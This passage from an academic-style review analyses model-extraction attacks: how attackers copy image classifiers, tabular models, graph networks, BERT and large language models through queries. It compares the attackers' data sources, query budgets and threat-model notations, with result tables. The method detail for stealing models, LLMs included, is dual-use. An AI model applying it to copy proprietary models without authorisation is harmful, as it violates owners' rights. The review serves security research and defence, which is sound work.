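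| Generated | 1,000 | 66.2% / 65.9% | 66.1% / 66.3% | 66.8% / 67.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 95.3% / 91.7% | 95.3% / 93.4% | 95.4% / 95.4% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 87.6% / 87.8% | 89.4% / 89.6% | 91.4% / 91.8% |
| Generated | 45,000 | 78.9% / 78.8% | 77.1% / 77.3% | 73.8% / 74.0% |

CIFAR-10 gave the most accurate copy and the generated images gave the least accurate one for every combination of target, substitute and budget. A thousand CIFAR-10 photographs produced a more accurate copy than 45,000 generated images. With larger budgets, copies trained on CINIC-10 came closer in accuracy to those trained on CIFAR-10, while those trained on generated images fell further behind. Against the SimpleNet target, CINIC-10's lead over the generated images grew from 2.4 to 8.7 points. Collecting real photographs may therefore help an attacker little at 1,000 queries, but it helps a lot at 45,000.

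### Which data carries the target's mistakes

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits the fidelity of a copy, because a substitute learns the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. Their figures also make it possible to work out how many mistakes each kind of data passes on:

share of mistakes matched = (fidelity − joint accuracy) / (100% − target's accuracy)

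Joint accuracy is the share of test images that both models classify correctly. For ResNet-18 after 45,000 queries, the formula gives these results:

| Attacker's data | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23% | 30% | 44% |
| CINIC-10 | 43% | 43% | 47% |
| Generated | 38% | 37% | 36% |

For the two targets trained from scratch, copies made from the target's own training photographs repeated the fewest of its mistakes. This fits the earlier evidence that a target answers nearly all its training records correctly, so its answers to them contain few errors. Less accurate copies also match more mistakes by chance, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the copies made from generated images were less accurate than those made from CINIC-10 and still matched fewer.

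The limit on fidelity may therefore depend partly on the data. Even here, the ResNet-34 substitute reached 91.95% fidelity against the SimpleNet target, slightly above the target's accuracy. In the ML-Doctor experiments, copies made from fresh images had fidelity that exceeded their targets' accuracy by a wider margin.

### Were the CIFAR-10 images removed from CINIC-10?

CINIC-10 is an awkward choice for problem-domain data because it contains all of CIFAR-10. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset, which combines those 60,000 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same 32 by 32 pixels. The dataset has three equal splits, each with 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who drew 45,000 images at random from the training split would get about 10,000 from CIFAR-10's own training set.

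The March paper doesn't mention removing these images, but the thesis says Oliynyk filtered them out, leaving 70,000 images in each split. This is easy because the file names show where each image came from. The two works report the same scores, so the label "problem-domain" appears to be correct. Filtering by file name would miss any photograph that had entered both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet independently, though there are probably few of these.

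Even after filtering, CINIC-10 is unusually convenient problem-domain data, because Darlow and colleagues picked ImageNet categories to match the ten classes and took exactly 21,000 pictures for each. But its pictures are messier than CIFAR-10's. The object isn't always in the centre, people are holding some of the dogs, and the deer class includes cows and goats.

In earlier work, Correia-Silva and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with STL10, a worse match than CINIC-10 because it shares only nine of the ten classes. They removed the unmatched class from each dataset, so their substitute's 90.0% accuracy comes from a nine-class test and isn't directly comparable with the 89.4% that ResNet-18 reached with CINIC-10.

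### Why simple data makes an attack look better than it is

An attacker normally measures a copy's accuracy on validation images from their own collection. The next table compares that accuracy with accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, for ResNet-18 against the pre-trained target.

| Queries | CINIC-10: validation | CINIC-10: test | Generated: validation | Generated: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
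| 1,000 | 67.2% | 73.2% | 95.9% | 66.8% |
| 5,000 | 73.2% | 83.8% | 96.9% | 72.0% |
| 10,000 | 74.8% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 70.5% |
| 20,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 97.6% | 69.0% |
| 45,000 | 77.5% | 91.4% | 97.7% | 73.8% |

With CINIC-10, the attacker would underestimate the copy's performance. With generated images, the attacker would overestimate it by 24 to 29 points and would see steady improvement between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, while the copy was getting worse on real photographs.

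Oliynyk and colleagues attribute this to CINIC-10 being more complex than CIFAR-10, and the generated images being simpler. All 5,000 generated cat images came from the prompt "cat photo", with instructions to avoid cropped pictures and blurry backgrounds. After training on a thousand such images, a substitute model has apparently learned most of what it needs to classify the rest. It has been trained on few images of cats half hidden behind a sofa, but the validation set contains few such images either, so validation is unlikely to reveal this weakness.

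"Simple" here seems to mean lacking variety rather than easy to classify, because the three targets were slightly less accurate on the generated images (88.5%, 91.4% and 96.8%) than on real photographs. Some of the images also looked real. In a survey for the thesis, 241 people tried to pick the real photograph from each of ten pairs and averaged fewer than five correct answers. However, the pairs were hand-picked and left out the generator's obvious failures, such as a deer with two heads.

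A low validation score can reflect either varied images or unreliable answers from the target, and CINIC-10's low scores may reflect both. When Darlow and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the true labels of the full CINIC-10, it misclassified 9.73% of the test images. Even if every error was on an ImageNet picture, it classified more than 87% of those pictures correctly. The substitutes in the table reached at most 77.5%. They had fewer training images, but they also learned from a target trained on CIFAR-10, which probably mislabelled many of the unfamiliar ImageNet pictures.

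The paper concludes that more complex problem-domain data produces better copies than simpler data. The results for CINIC-10 and the generated images support this, but the CINIC-10 images are real, so complexity may not be the reason. Researchers could isolate its effect by attacking with only the clear, centred pictures in CINIC-10. The original data produced the best copies throughout, so extra complexity gave no advantage over it.

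Validation may also have taken more queries than the paper suggests. With the stated 5,000 images, every score would be a multiple of 0.02%, but one of the CINIC-10 fidelity scores is 74.01%. That validation set must have been a different size, perhaps the whole 70,000-image split. Querying all of those images would far exceed the largest stated budget.

### What a pre-trained substitute already knows

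The choice of substitute made a large difference when there were few queries. These are the accuracies against the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch:

| Attacker's data | SimpleNet from scratch, 1,000 queries | Pre-trained ResNet-18, 1,000 queries | SimpleNet from scratch, 45,000 queries | Pre-trained ResNet-18, 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 82.3% | 90.5% | 95.3% |
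| CINIC-10 | 41.3% | 71.3% | 84.4% | 89.4% |
| Generated | 24.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 77.1% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because the two networks also have different designs and the study included no ResNet-18 trained from scratch. But SimpleNet reached 90.5% when it had enough photographs, so its design can hardly explain most of the 30 to 42 points it lost at 1,000 queries.

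A network pre-trained on ImageNet already responds to features such as fur, feathers and wheels. The attacker replaces its last layer with a ten-output layer, trains that layer on the target's predictions and then adjusts the whole network. The attacker needs the queries mostly to connect these features with the target's ten labels. Describing this attacker's data as "1,000 generated images" leaves out the more than a million labelled photographs used in pre-training.

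Pre-training can also make the attacker's collections less distinct. CINIC-10's remaining pictures came from the ImageNet database, so the substitute may already have learned from larger versions of some of them. In their August 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues argue that pre-trained models are an overlooked part of the attacker's knowledge, and that these models aren't equally available or useful for every task.

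How the owner trained the target mattered less than earlier work had suggested. In Atli and colleagues' 2019 experiments, a substitute copied from a small CIFAR-10 target trained from scratch was 27 points less accurate than one copied from a pre-trained target. Here, when the attacker had CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10 data, training ResNet-34 from scratch lowered fidelity by only about 2 points. The 2019 attacker had only assorted ImageNet photographs, so training from scratch may protect a model mainly against attackers without suitable images.

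The pattern was different with generated images. After 45,000 queries, SimpleNet reached 68.3% fidelity against either target trained from scratch, but 51.0% against the pre-trained one. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to train the substitute in the same way as the target. But the pre-trained ResNet-18 substitute also did worst against the pre-trained target with 45,000 generated images, so a mismatch in training can't fully explain the lower fidelity.

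### In which sense was the attacker data-free?

Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images. The thesis states that LAION-5B does not include CIFAR-10 and concludes that the generator had no prior exposure to the original dataset. The generator was still trained on other real photographs, so the attack is not strictly data-free.

Even in the loose sense, only the attacks with SimpleNet clearly qualify, because both ResNet substitutes had been trained on ImageNet. When the attack on the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch used 10,000 randomly chosen generated images, the SimpleNet substitute reached 43.0% accuracy and the ResNet-18 substitute reached 73.7%.

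The paper's main claim for its data-free attack is that it works with only 10,000 queries, where earlier ones took millions. That result comes from ResNet-18, which reached 78.5% when the attacker also used active learning to choose the most informative images. The attack does save queries, but its generator and substitute had both already learned from real photographs. DFME, one of the earlier attacks, used neither a generator nor a substitute trained that way.

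The attacker also had to know the names of the ten classes to write the prompts. For birds, the researchers listed 31 kinds, from cassowary to nuthatch, to make the pictures more varied. They warn that such a list could mislead the substitute's training if the attacker doesn't know which kinds the original data contains. They also changed "airplane" to "plane" because "airplane" always produced the same type of aircraft in flight.

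### One target task

These results are all for CIFAR-10, which 38 of the 47 papers in the August 2025 review also used for a target model. Its classes are everyday animals and vehicles, which ImageNet and Stable Diffusion both cover well. An attacker copying a classifier of kidney cells might find no counterpart to CINIC-10, get poor images from the generator and gain less from pre-training. The results therefore don't show how large the gaps would be for such a task, though original data would probably still work best.

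For CIFAR-10 itself, there is strong evidence that the source of the images matters. ResNet-18's accuracy was 16 to 22 points lower with generated images than with CIFAR-10 photographs, after 45,000 queries in both cases.

The experiment didn't include unrelated photographs, so it can't show whether generated images work better than they do. The paper instead compares its attack with earlier ones. At 10,000 queries, it reports 78.55% fidelity for generated images and 77.80% for the best earlier attack with non-problem-domain data. The earlier attack had a different setup and received probabilities rather than labels, so a lead of less than one percentage point is weak evidence about the images. Running the same attack with photographs of house numbers, and then repeating all four versions on a medical target, would be a much better test.

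## Tables, graphs and text, where the image categories fit less well

The four categories sort attackers by the images they hold. With tables, an attacker can know a lot about the training data without holding any records, because hospitals, banks and statistics offices publish averages. With graphs, the attacker may know which nodes are connected but nothing else about them. A language model learns from several bodies of text in turn, so its "training distribution" can mean more than one thing.

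### Statistics without records

An attacker who wants to copy a classifier of customers or patients can make up the records. The simplest way is to draw each value from its own distribution, called the marginal distribution. If P₁ to P_d are the marginals of d features, the invented records follow

P(x₁, …, x_d) = P₁(x₁) · P₂(x₂) · … · P_d(x_d)

Real records follow this product only if the features are independent. In a census, marital status depends on age, so the attacker will sometimes query the target with an unlikely record, such as a widowed 17-year-old.

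*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) measured how much such mistakes matter. The target model used 11 attributes to predict whether people in the Adult Income dataset, from the 1994 US census, earned more than $50,000. It was 84.70% accurate. One attacker had real records that the target had not trained on, another knew only each attribute's marginal distribution, and a third knew neither and chose every value uniformly at random from its possible range.

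With each prediction, the attackers also received a counterfactual explanation, a similar record that the target would classify the other way. For a 33-year-old with a predicted income of $50,000 or less, one counterfactual had a doctorate and a large capital gain. The fidelity ranges in the table cover attackers who did and didn't know the target's architecture, and explanation software that did and didn't use the training data.

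| Attacker's knowledge | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh records | 89.0–89.4% | 94.2–94.9% |
| Marginals only | 86.2–86.5% | 92.6–93.5% |
| Neither | 81.6–82.3% | 83.7–85.8% |

With 1,000 queries, the marginals worked nearly as well as real records. The attacker who had only the marginals hardly needed to know which values occur together, because the target model labelled every combination the attacker made up.

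Aïvodji and colleagues also report that even the attacker without any knowledge of the data did better than an ordinary attack with 8,059 real records and no explanations, which reached 81.28% fidelity and 76.06% accuracy. That baseline looks too weak for the comparison to show much. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicted this would be just as accurate. If the baseline copy did so, a constant answer scores about 81% fidelity. The attacker without any knowledge would then have gained only 2 to 5 points over that, and the one with the marginals 11 to 12.

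*SoK* recommends comparing an attack that uses explanations with the same attack without them. Aïvodji and colleagues did not run the marginals attack without counterfactuals, so their results can't show how much the statistics help an attack on a service that returns only predictions.

### TEMPEST and published averages

*First to Possess His Statistics* (Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues, 2021) tested TEMPEST, an attack of this kind that needs no explanations. The attacker draws each feature from a normal distribution with the published mean and variance, or uniformly between the minimum and maximum if only those are available. In 2016, BigML's service displayed enough information about its customers' data for either version of the attack.

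Tables also make it harder for an attacker to reproduce the rescaling that most models apply to their inputs. An attacker knows that pixel values run from 0 to 255, but may not know which range of insulin levels a hospital used. Tasumi and colleagues argue that earlier data-free attacks avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker can scale inputs as the target does. TEMPEST sends values in ordinary units and leaves the scaling to the target.

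The attack is called data-free because the attacker has no sample from the training set. It meets the loose sense of the term, since the substitute model learns only from invented records. Whether it meets the strict sense depends on whether a statistic counts as data, since a statistic such as the mean blood pressure of 500 patients is calculated from real records but doesn't contain any of them.

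In the main experiments, the statistics came from one fifth of a dataset and the target's training records from another fifth, so the attacker had statistics for almost exactly the right population. For the categorical features of Adult Income, the attack drew values from actual records.

Under these favourable conditions, TEMPEST came within five points of the accuracy of PRADA, an attack that starts from real training records (usually ten per class). Knowing the mean and variance gave better copies than knowing the minimum and maximum on all four datasets. On two datasets with 14 and 9 features, though, TEMPEST was hardly more accurate than an attack that sent random numbers between 0 and 1, since random values often resemble a real person when there are only a few features. TEMPEST did much better than random numbers on Arrhythmia, a set of heart records with 279 features, where random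 values almost never resemble a real person.

When Tasumi and colleagues replaced about a tenth of the invented queries with real records, fidelity also rose more on Arrhythmia (6 to 10 points) than on Adult Income (about one point at most).

They then tried the attack with statistics that other researchers had published. The target diagnosed diabetes from eight features. They found means and variances for five of them, but only for patients who had the disease, and filled in the other three at random. Accuracy was about 15 points lower than with statistics from the dataset itself, and fidelity was about 30 points lower. The copy identified every patient with diabetes, but it also misclassified healthy people, and a model that diagnosed everyone with diabetes would identify every patient too.

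The published figures came from studies of Pima Indians, the same population that the dataset describes. Statistics from the right population can thus still describe the wrong part of it. Saying that the attacker knows "the mean and variance" is too vague without specifying whose mean and variance they are.

The same method failed on images. After 37,500 queries against a handwritten-digit classifier, TEMPEST reached 36.2% fidelity, compared with 95.8% for PRADA with real samples. Drawing each pixel separately from its own distribution produces a picture that looks nothing like a digit. This may be why the image categories don't include an attacker who knows only statistics about the training data.

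### Attributes, connections and a second graph

A graph consists of nodes and the connections between them. In Cora, a standard dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the connections are citations. A graph neural network classifies each paper using its attributes and those of the papers connected to it. An attacker who knows a paper's attributes but not its citations therefore has only part of the model's input.

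Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, describe the attacker's knowledge as

knowledge = ( X, A, G′ )

X is the attributes of nodes in the target's graph, A is the connections in that graph, and G′ is a shadow graph, a separate graph from the same domain. An attacker can have or lack each of these, which gives eight combinations. Wu and colleagues tested seven and left the attacker with none of them as an open problem. These are some of the fidelity results on three citation networks:

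| What the attacker has | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of some nodes and the connections around them | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Attributes of some nodes | 82.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| All connections, no attributes | 80.9% | 60.2% | 72.8% |
| Shadow graph | 79.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| Shadow graph, attributes of some nodes and the connections around them | 79.0% | 73.6% | 83.7% |

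An attacker who lacks part of the graph data fills it in. In a graph of papers, the attacker can estimate a paper's missing attributes by averaging those of the papers connected to it, since connected papers tend to be alike, and can use an algorithm to guess missing connections from the attributes. An attacker who knows only the connections gives each paper a number in place of its attributes. The resulting copy of the model can classify papers in the target's graph, but not new ones.

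The last two rows are for different target models than the first three, so the two groups aren't comparable. As Wu and colleagues describe the shadow graph attack, the attacker trains on the shadow graph's own labels and sends the target no queries, so the 79.0% on Cora is the agreement between two models that learned similar tasks separately. Adding queries about nodes in the target's graph didn't raise fidelity on Cora and raised it by about two points on the other two datasets, so an attacker with a good shadow graph gained little from querying the target.

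The distinction between training records and fresh samples is also unclear for graphs. Wu and colleagues trained the target on Cora using the labels of only 140 papers but the attributes and citations of every paper in the graph. Most of the attacker's nodes are fresh samples if the "training set" means the 140 labelled papers, but all of them are training records if it means the whole graph.

### Graph foundation models

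A more recent type of model learns from many graphs and can then classify nodes in new ones. In November 2025, Xu, Qian and colleagues attacked one of these models, GraphCLIP, in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*. GraphCLIP has a graph encoder, which turns a node and its surroundings into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for sentences. To classify a node, the model picks the sentence, such as "a paper about deep learning", whose embedding is closest to the node's.

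GraphCLIP's developers trained the graph encoder on five graphs paired with written summaries. The attackers don't have the summaries, which Xu and colleagues assume to be private, but they can all download the text encoder. They train a smaller graph encoder to return the same embeddings as the target.

| Attacker | Graphs used for queries | Further limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five pre-training graphs | None |
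| 2 | Pre-training graphs from one domain | None |
| 3 | Pre-training graphs of academic papers | 100 to 1,000 queries |
| 4 | Only the graph the attacker wants to classify | 100 queries |
| 5 | All five pre-training graphs | Attributes known for 1 or 10% of nodes |
| 6 | Three other public graphs | Pre-training graphs unknown |

The six attackers can't be ranked on a single scale from strong to weak, because they differ in aim and budget as well as data. Attackers 1, 5 and 6 all aim to copy the full model, so they are easier to compare. The next table gives their average fidelity over seven test graphs for three substitute model designs, from the largest (GPS) to the smallest (GCN).

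| Attacker's graphs | GPS | GAT | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pre-training graphs | 85.8% | 83.0% | 80.2% |
| Pre-training graphs with most attributes missing | 90.4% | 84.2% | 82.2% |
| Three other public graphs | 82.8% | 78.6% | 67.8% |

Surprisingly, the attacker who knew less about the training data and had to invent most of the attributes got a better copy of the model than the one who knew them all.

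Xu and colleagues call the sixth attack "training-data-free", using "free" in yet another sense. The attacker queries with graphs that contain more than 260,000 real nodes, and these graphs only have to differ from those used in pre-training. One is about academic papers and two are about online shopping. The pre-training graphs covered both fields, so under the image categories this looks much more like problem-domain data.

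None of the three public graphs was a social network, which seems to have mattered. On Instagram, the GCN substitute's fidelity was 81.3% with the pre-training graphs and 48.6% without them. On a graph of history books, for which the attacker had a graph of children's books, GPS lost less than half a point. An average over all the test graphs doesn't show how much fidelity depends on whether the attacker has a graph from the relevant field.

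A graph from the pre-training data can also be a poor source of queries. GraphCLIP's pre-training data included both PubMed, a graph of medical papers, and OGBN-ArXiv. With 1,000 queries from PubMed, the GAT substitute averaged 64.3% fidelity on three academic test graphs. With 1,000 from OGBN-ArXiv, it averaged 82.9%, and with only 100 it averaged 73.2%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the queries should resemble the graphs on which the attacker will use the substitute. Variety may also have mattered, since PubMed has three classes and OGBN-ArXiv has 40.

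### Copying BERT with random words

Google trained the language model BERT to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Developers can fine-tune it for a task by training it further on examples of that task. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied several fine-tuned versions without using any of the fine-tuning examples.

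One attacker sent strings of random words and another sent text from Wikipedia. Both adjusted their queries to the task. For MNLI, which uses pairs of sentences, they made the second sentence by replacing three words in the first. For SQuAD, which asks questions about a paragraph, they shuffled words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. They sent as many queries as the task had fine-tuning examples, which ranged from about 67,000 to 393,000.

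| Task | Target | Random words | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |

The scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD, where they measure how much the words of two answers overlap. The Wikipedia result on MNLI is about the same as the one Shafran and colleagues got with a tenth of the real sentence pairs, but it took ten times as many queries.

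Querying with random words sometimes failed to produce a usable copy, as on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A copy made with Wikipedia text was 66.8% accurate on BoolQ, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%. With fifty times as many queries, the Wikipedia attack reached 72.7%, compared with 76.1% for the target model.

Krishna and colleagues state that their queries assume no access to the target's dataset or its distribution. This is doubtful for SQuAD, because its paragraphs come from Wikipedia and so did the attacker's, although the attacker's questions were nonsensical. Using Wikipedia text instead of random words gained 7 points on SQuAD and less than 2 on film reviews and sentence pairs. This would fit an advantage from the shared source, although the scores aren't on the same scale.

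The substitute also started from BERT, so it could already handle English. To measure how much this helped, the researchers attacked the SQuAD target with QANet, a smaller network trained from scratch. It scored 70.3 when it learned from the target's answers to the real questions, 54.0 with Wikipedia text and 43.2 with random words. QANet's score was therefore 16 points lower with Wikipedia text than with the real questions, while the BERT substitute scored only 4.5 points less than its target. The attacker could do without real questions largely because BERT's developers had already trained it on so much real text.

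Answers to nonsense also reveal less about what a target has learned. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD models on the same data from different random starting points. Agreement between the models' answers scored 90.4 on real questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Queries on which the five agreed made better training examples, but a real attacker has only one target and can't run this check directly.

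### Which text is the training distribution?

Suppose the bakery fine-tunes a public language model on 5,000 customers' emails and the staff's replies, and a rival wants to copy it. How much the rival knows about "the training distribution" depends on which text the term refers to.

If "original data" means the pre-training text, almost everyone has a sample. Language models learn from public writing, so a rival who queries a model with Wikipedia paragraphs may well be using original data, even in the narrow sense. But this doesn't help much in judging the threat to the bakery, because those paragraphs have nothing to do with its customers.

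If "training data" means the fine-tuning examples, the same paragraphs count as non-problem-domain data. Emails from the rival's customers are problem-domain data, and only someone with access to the bakery's inbox has original data. As with image classifiers, the old emails might produce a more accurate copy, while new emails to the bakery might produce one with higher fidelity.

If the rival wants to copy only the answers about allergens, the relevant distribution may be just the inputs for that task. The rival can easily write questions about allergens, and the bakery's emails about opening hours are of little use, even though they come from the fine-tuning data. On this reading, the attacker's position depends on what it wants to copy as well as on how the owner trained the model.

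Research on large language models often doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the training data. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the attacker's data as N prompts drawn from X, the space of all possible prompts, together with the target's answers. This definition doesn't specify how likely each prompt is, so it covers a rival who sends random words as well as one who has the bakery's inbox. Attackers' queries vary about as widely in practice. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) lists random words, Wikipedia text, questions in the style of SQuAD, inputs selected for the task and questions about specialist knowledge.

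*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) states its assumptions in more detail. The attacker sees only the target's text output, without probabilities, and has none of its private training data, but may know the target's field of use or model family. The attacker normally sends 1,000 queries, drawn from twelve public datasets that include users' conversations with chatbots, school mathematics problems and general knowledge questions. The attacker uses only the questions in these datasets, not the answers.

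The target in the main comparison is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Meta, its developer, has not published a full list of its training text, which may include some of the public questions. An attacker without private training data could therefore still be sending the target its own training examples, and neither the attacker nor the researchers could easily tell.

The substitute starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is smaller than the target, belongs to the same family and can already follow instructions. Meta probably trained both models on much of the same text. Liu and colleagues therefore test an attacker who starts with a model closely related to the target in their attack comparison. Someone copying a model from a company that releases none of its own would have to start with a less closely related one.

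## What a formal definition would have to state

Several researchers have already put parts of the attacker's knowledge into symbols. The table sets their notations side by side.

| Source | Notation | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliynyk and colleagues (2023) | (𝒳, P(X)) | The possible inputs and how likely each one is | The task, and how similar two distributions have to be |
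| Truong and colleagues | {𝒳, P(X), 𝒴, P(Y∣X)} | The same, plus the labels | How similar two datasets have to be |
| Orekondy and colleagues | P_V, P_A | The target's images and the attacker's images | How far apart the two are |
| Shafran and colleagues | (D_in, D_out, π) | Data from inside and outside the training distribution, and the rule for choosing queries | Whether D_in includes training records, and how far D_out is from D_in |
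| Liu and colleagues (ML-Doctor) | D^P, D^S, D^N | Part of the training set, fresh samples or no data | Data from any other source |
| Wu and colleagues | (X, A, G′) | Node attributes, connections and a separate graph | What puts two graphs in the same domain |
| Thesia and Suthar | D_proxy = ∅ | No images similar to the target's | What the public generator learned from |

Among the notations for images, only ML-Doctor's has separate symbols for training records and fresh samples from the same source. It has no symbol for images of the same subject from a different source, or for unrelated images. Shafran and colleagues' notation would label both as D_out.

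Some of the terms the symbols stand for are also imprecise. Shafran and colleagues say they follow the field in using "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" loosely. Liu and colleagues mention adding noise to real data as one way to make a shadow dataset, although noisy photographs come from a slightly different distribution than the originals.

### An attack setting in six parts

*SoK*, the September 2026 review of explanation-based attacks by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, covers more of the threat model. It describes an attack setting as

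T = ⟨ G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q ⟩

- **G** is the attacker's goal and the asset at risk, such as a copy of the model.
- **K_M** is knowledge of the model, including its parameters, architecture and training data.
- **O** is the form of the prediction, such as a label or a set of probabilities.
- **A_E** is how the attacker gets an explanation. The service may return it, or the attacker may derive it from predictions, obtain a report made for somebody else, have an insider's access, or use a published explanation of the whole model.
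- **K_D** is auxiliary data and knowledge.
- **Q** is the query budget, and whether the attacker can adapt later queries to earlier answers.

Two attacks are comparable only if they match on the parts that matter for their goal. For example, MEGEX and DFME both copy an image classifier without real images, and they differ mainly in A_E, because MEGEX also receives gradients. Oksuz and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, DFME reached 81.13% accuracy after 20 million queries, while MEGEX reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million and 91.61% after 20 million. The DFME figure comes from a reproduction that fell short of the 88.1% in the original paper, so the true reduction in queries may be smaller.

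The review gives a formula for such comparisons:

gain from explanations = M(o, e, K, Q) − M(o, K, Q)

M is the attack's score, o the prediction, e the explanation and K the auxiliary knowledge. Since K is the same in both terms, nobody has to define it precisely. To measure the value of data, a researcher would have to change K instead:

gain from data = M(o, K₁, Q) − M(o, K₂, Q)

The review doesn't include this second formula, but *Attackers Can Do Better* reports the numbers it needs. For ResNet-18 with 45,000 queries against the pre-trained target, using CIFAR-10 photographs instead of generated images raised accuracy by 21.6 points. This result compares two particular collections, and extending it to "original data" and "data-free" attacks requires a rule for which other collections belong in each category.

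The six parts don't supply that rule. The review recommends that researchers report the "distribution match" of auxiliary data but gives no way to measure it. It also puts knowledge of the training data under K_M and auxiliary data under K_D. A rival who sends Monday's pictures to the bakery's classifier has both, so two readers could categorize the same attack differently.

### Surrogate data in related attacks

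The same problem arises in evasion attacks, where someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, and in poisoning attacks, where someone tampers with the training data. Attackers often prepare these attacks on a substitute model, and they need their own data to train it.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w)

An attacker's knowledge can be written as (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the learned parameters. A hat marks anything the attacker knows only in part. An attacker who knows the features and the algorithm but has to collect substitute data is written (D̂, X, f, ŵ), and one who knows none of the four exactly is written (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

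Biggio and Roli assume that the substitute data, D̂, comes from "a similar source", ideally the same distribution. D̂ could therefore stand for many different datasets, such as Tuesday's loaves from the same bakery or loaves from another bakery.

They also argue that a "zero-knowledge" attacker always knows something about the training data. Anyone who knows that a classifier tells animals apart knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. For most services, the attacker knows what the classes are. The attacker in Knockoff Nets may not, but still knows that the inputs are pictures.

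Using one symbol for both a dataset and the distribution it came from can also make it unclear which one the attacker knows. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) uses D for the training data, but two paragraphs later describes an attacker who knows "the training distribution D". This attacker then trains a substitute on "the same training data", whereas an attacker who knew only the distribution would have to draw new data from it.

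*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) distinguishes the training records from their source by using D for the training set and p for the process that generates the data. This distinction takes only one more symbol. The attacker's set, D̂, "ideally" comes from p. Replacing "ideally" is harder, because a formal definition would have to state how far the attacker's data may depart from p.

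Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker by features, algorithm, instances and leverage (the features the attacker can change). The instances are labelled examples, which may be "a subset or an approximation" of the victim's training set. Unlike "subset", "approximation" has no exact meaning here, so it could cover almost any set of labelled examples.

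To make up for this, they ask whether the attacker knows the whole training set, whether the attacker knows part of it, and whether the attacker's examples are enough to train a robust classifier. The last question is about how useful the data is rather than where it came from, since unrelated but varied photographs might well be enough.

Suciu and colleagues also check whether published threat models specify each kind of knowledge, omit it or do not need it. The same check would be useful for model stealing. An attack that solves equations for the weights does not need training data, while a paper that never mentions the attacker's data leaves out something the reader needs.

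### Privacy attacks as games

Some definitions of privacy attacks go further and specify the whole experiment. The review *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) collects such definitions for attacks that reveal something about the training data. It does not cover model stealing, but much of its method carries over.

Each attack becomes a game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the model. One version of membership inference goes like this:

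1. The challenger draws a training set S of n records from a distribution 𝒟.
2. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from S or draw one from 𝒟.
3. The challenger trains a model on S.
4. The attacker receives the record, the model, the training algorithm, n and 𝒟, and guesses how the coin fell.

Guessing at random succeeds half the time, so a raw success rate overstates what the attacker learned. Salem and colleagues therefore prefer the advantage over a baseline:

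advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the success rate of an attacker who has the same prior knowledge but no access to the model. If the baseline for guessing a coin flip is 0.5, an attacker who guesses correctly 60% of the time has an advantage of (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2.

Games can also make a query budget exact. The challenger counts the queries, answers the first N and returns nothing after that.

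The treatment of the attacker's data doesn't carry over as well to model stealing. Most membership inference attacks assume that the attacker has data similar to the training data, so in the games the attacker gets 𝒟 itself. That is a cautious assumption for someone testing a defence, because extra knowledge can only help the attacker. In model stealing, it would remove the differences between attackers that the categories describe, since every attacker could draw unlimited samples. If 𝒟 included the labels, an attacker with unlimited computing power could work out the most accurate possible classifier without sending a query.

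### An illustrative definition

The definition below is only an illustration. It combines parts of the models above, and no source proposes it.

1. The owner draws a training set S of n records from a distribution 𝒟 and trains the target model f on it.
2. The attacker receives auxiliary information a, which may depend on S, on 𝒟 or on neither.
3. The attacker also receives a list L of public models.
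4. The attacker sends at most q queries and gets answers in a stated form, such as labels.
5. The attacker produces a substitute model f̂.
6. A referee scores f̂ on fresh samples (x, y) from 𝒟.

The scores are

fidelity(a, L, q) = Pr[ f̂(x) = f(x) ]

accuracy(a, L, q) = Pr[ f̂(x) = y ]

Following Salem and colleagues, the baseline is an attacker who has the same a and L but sends no queries:

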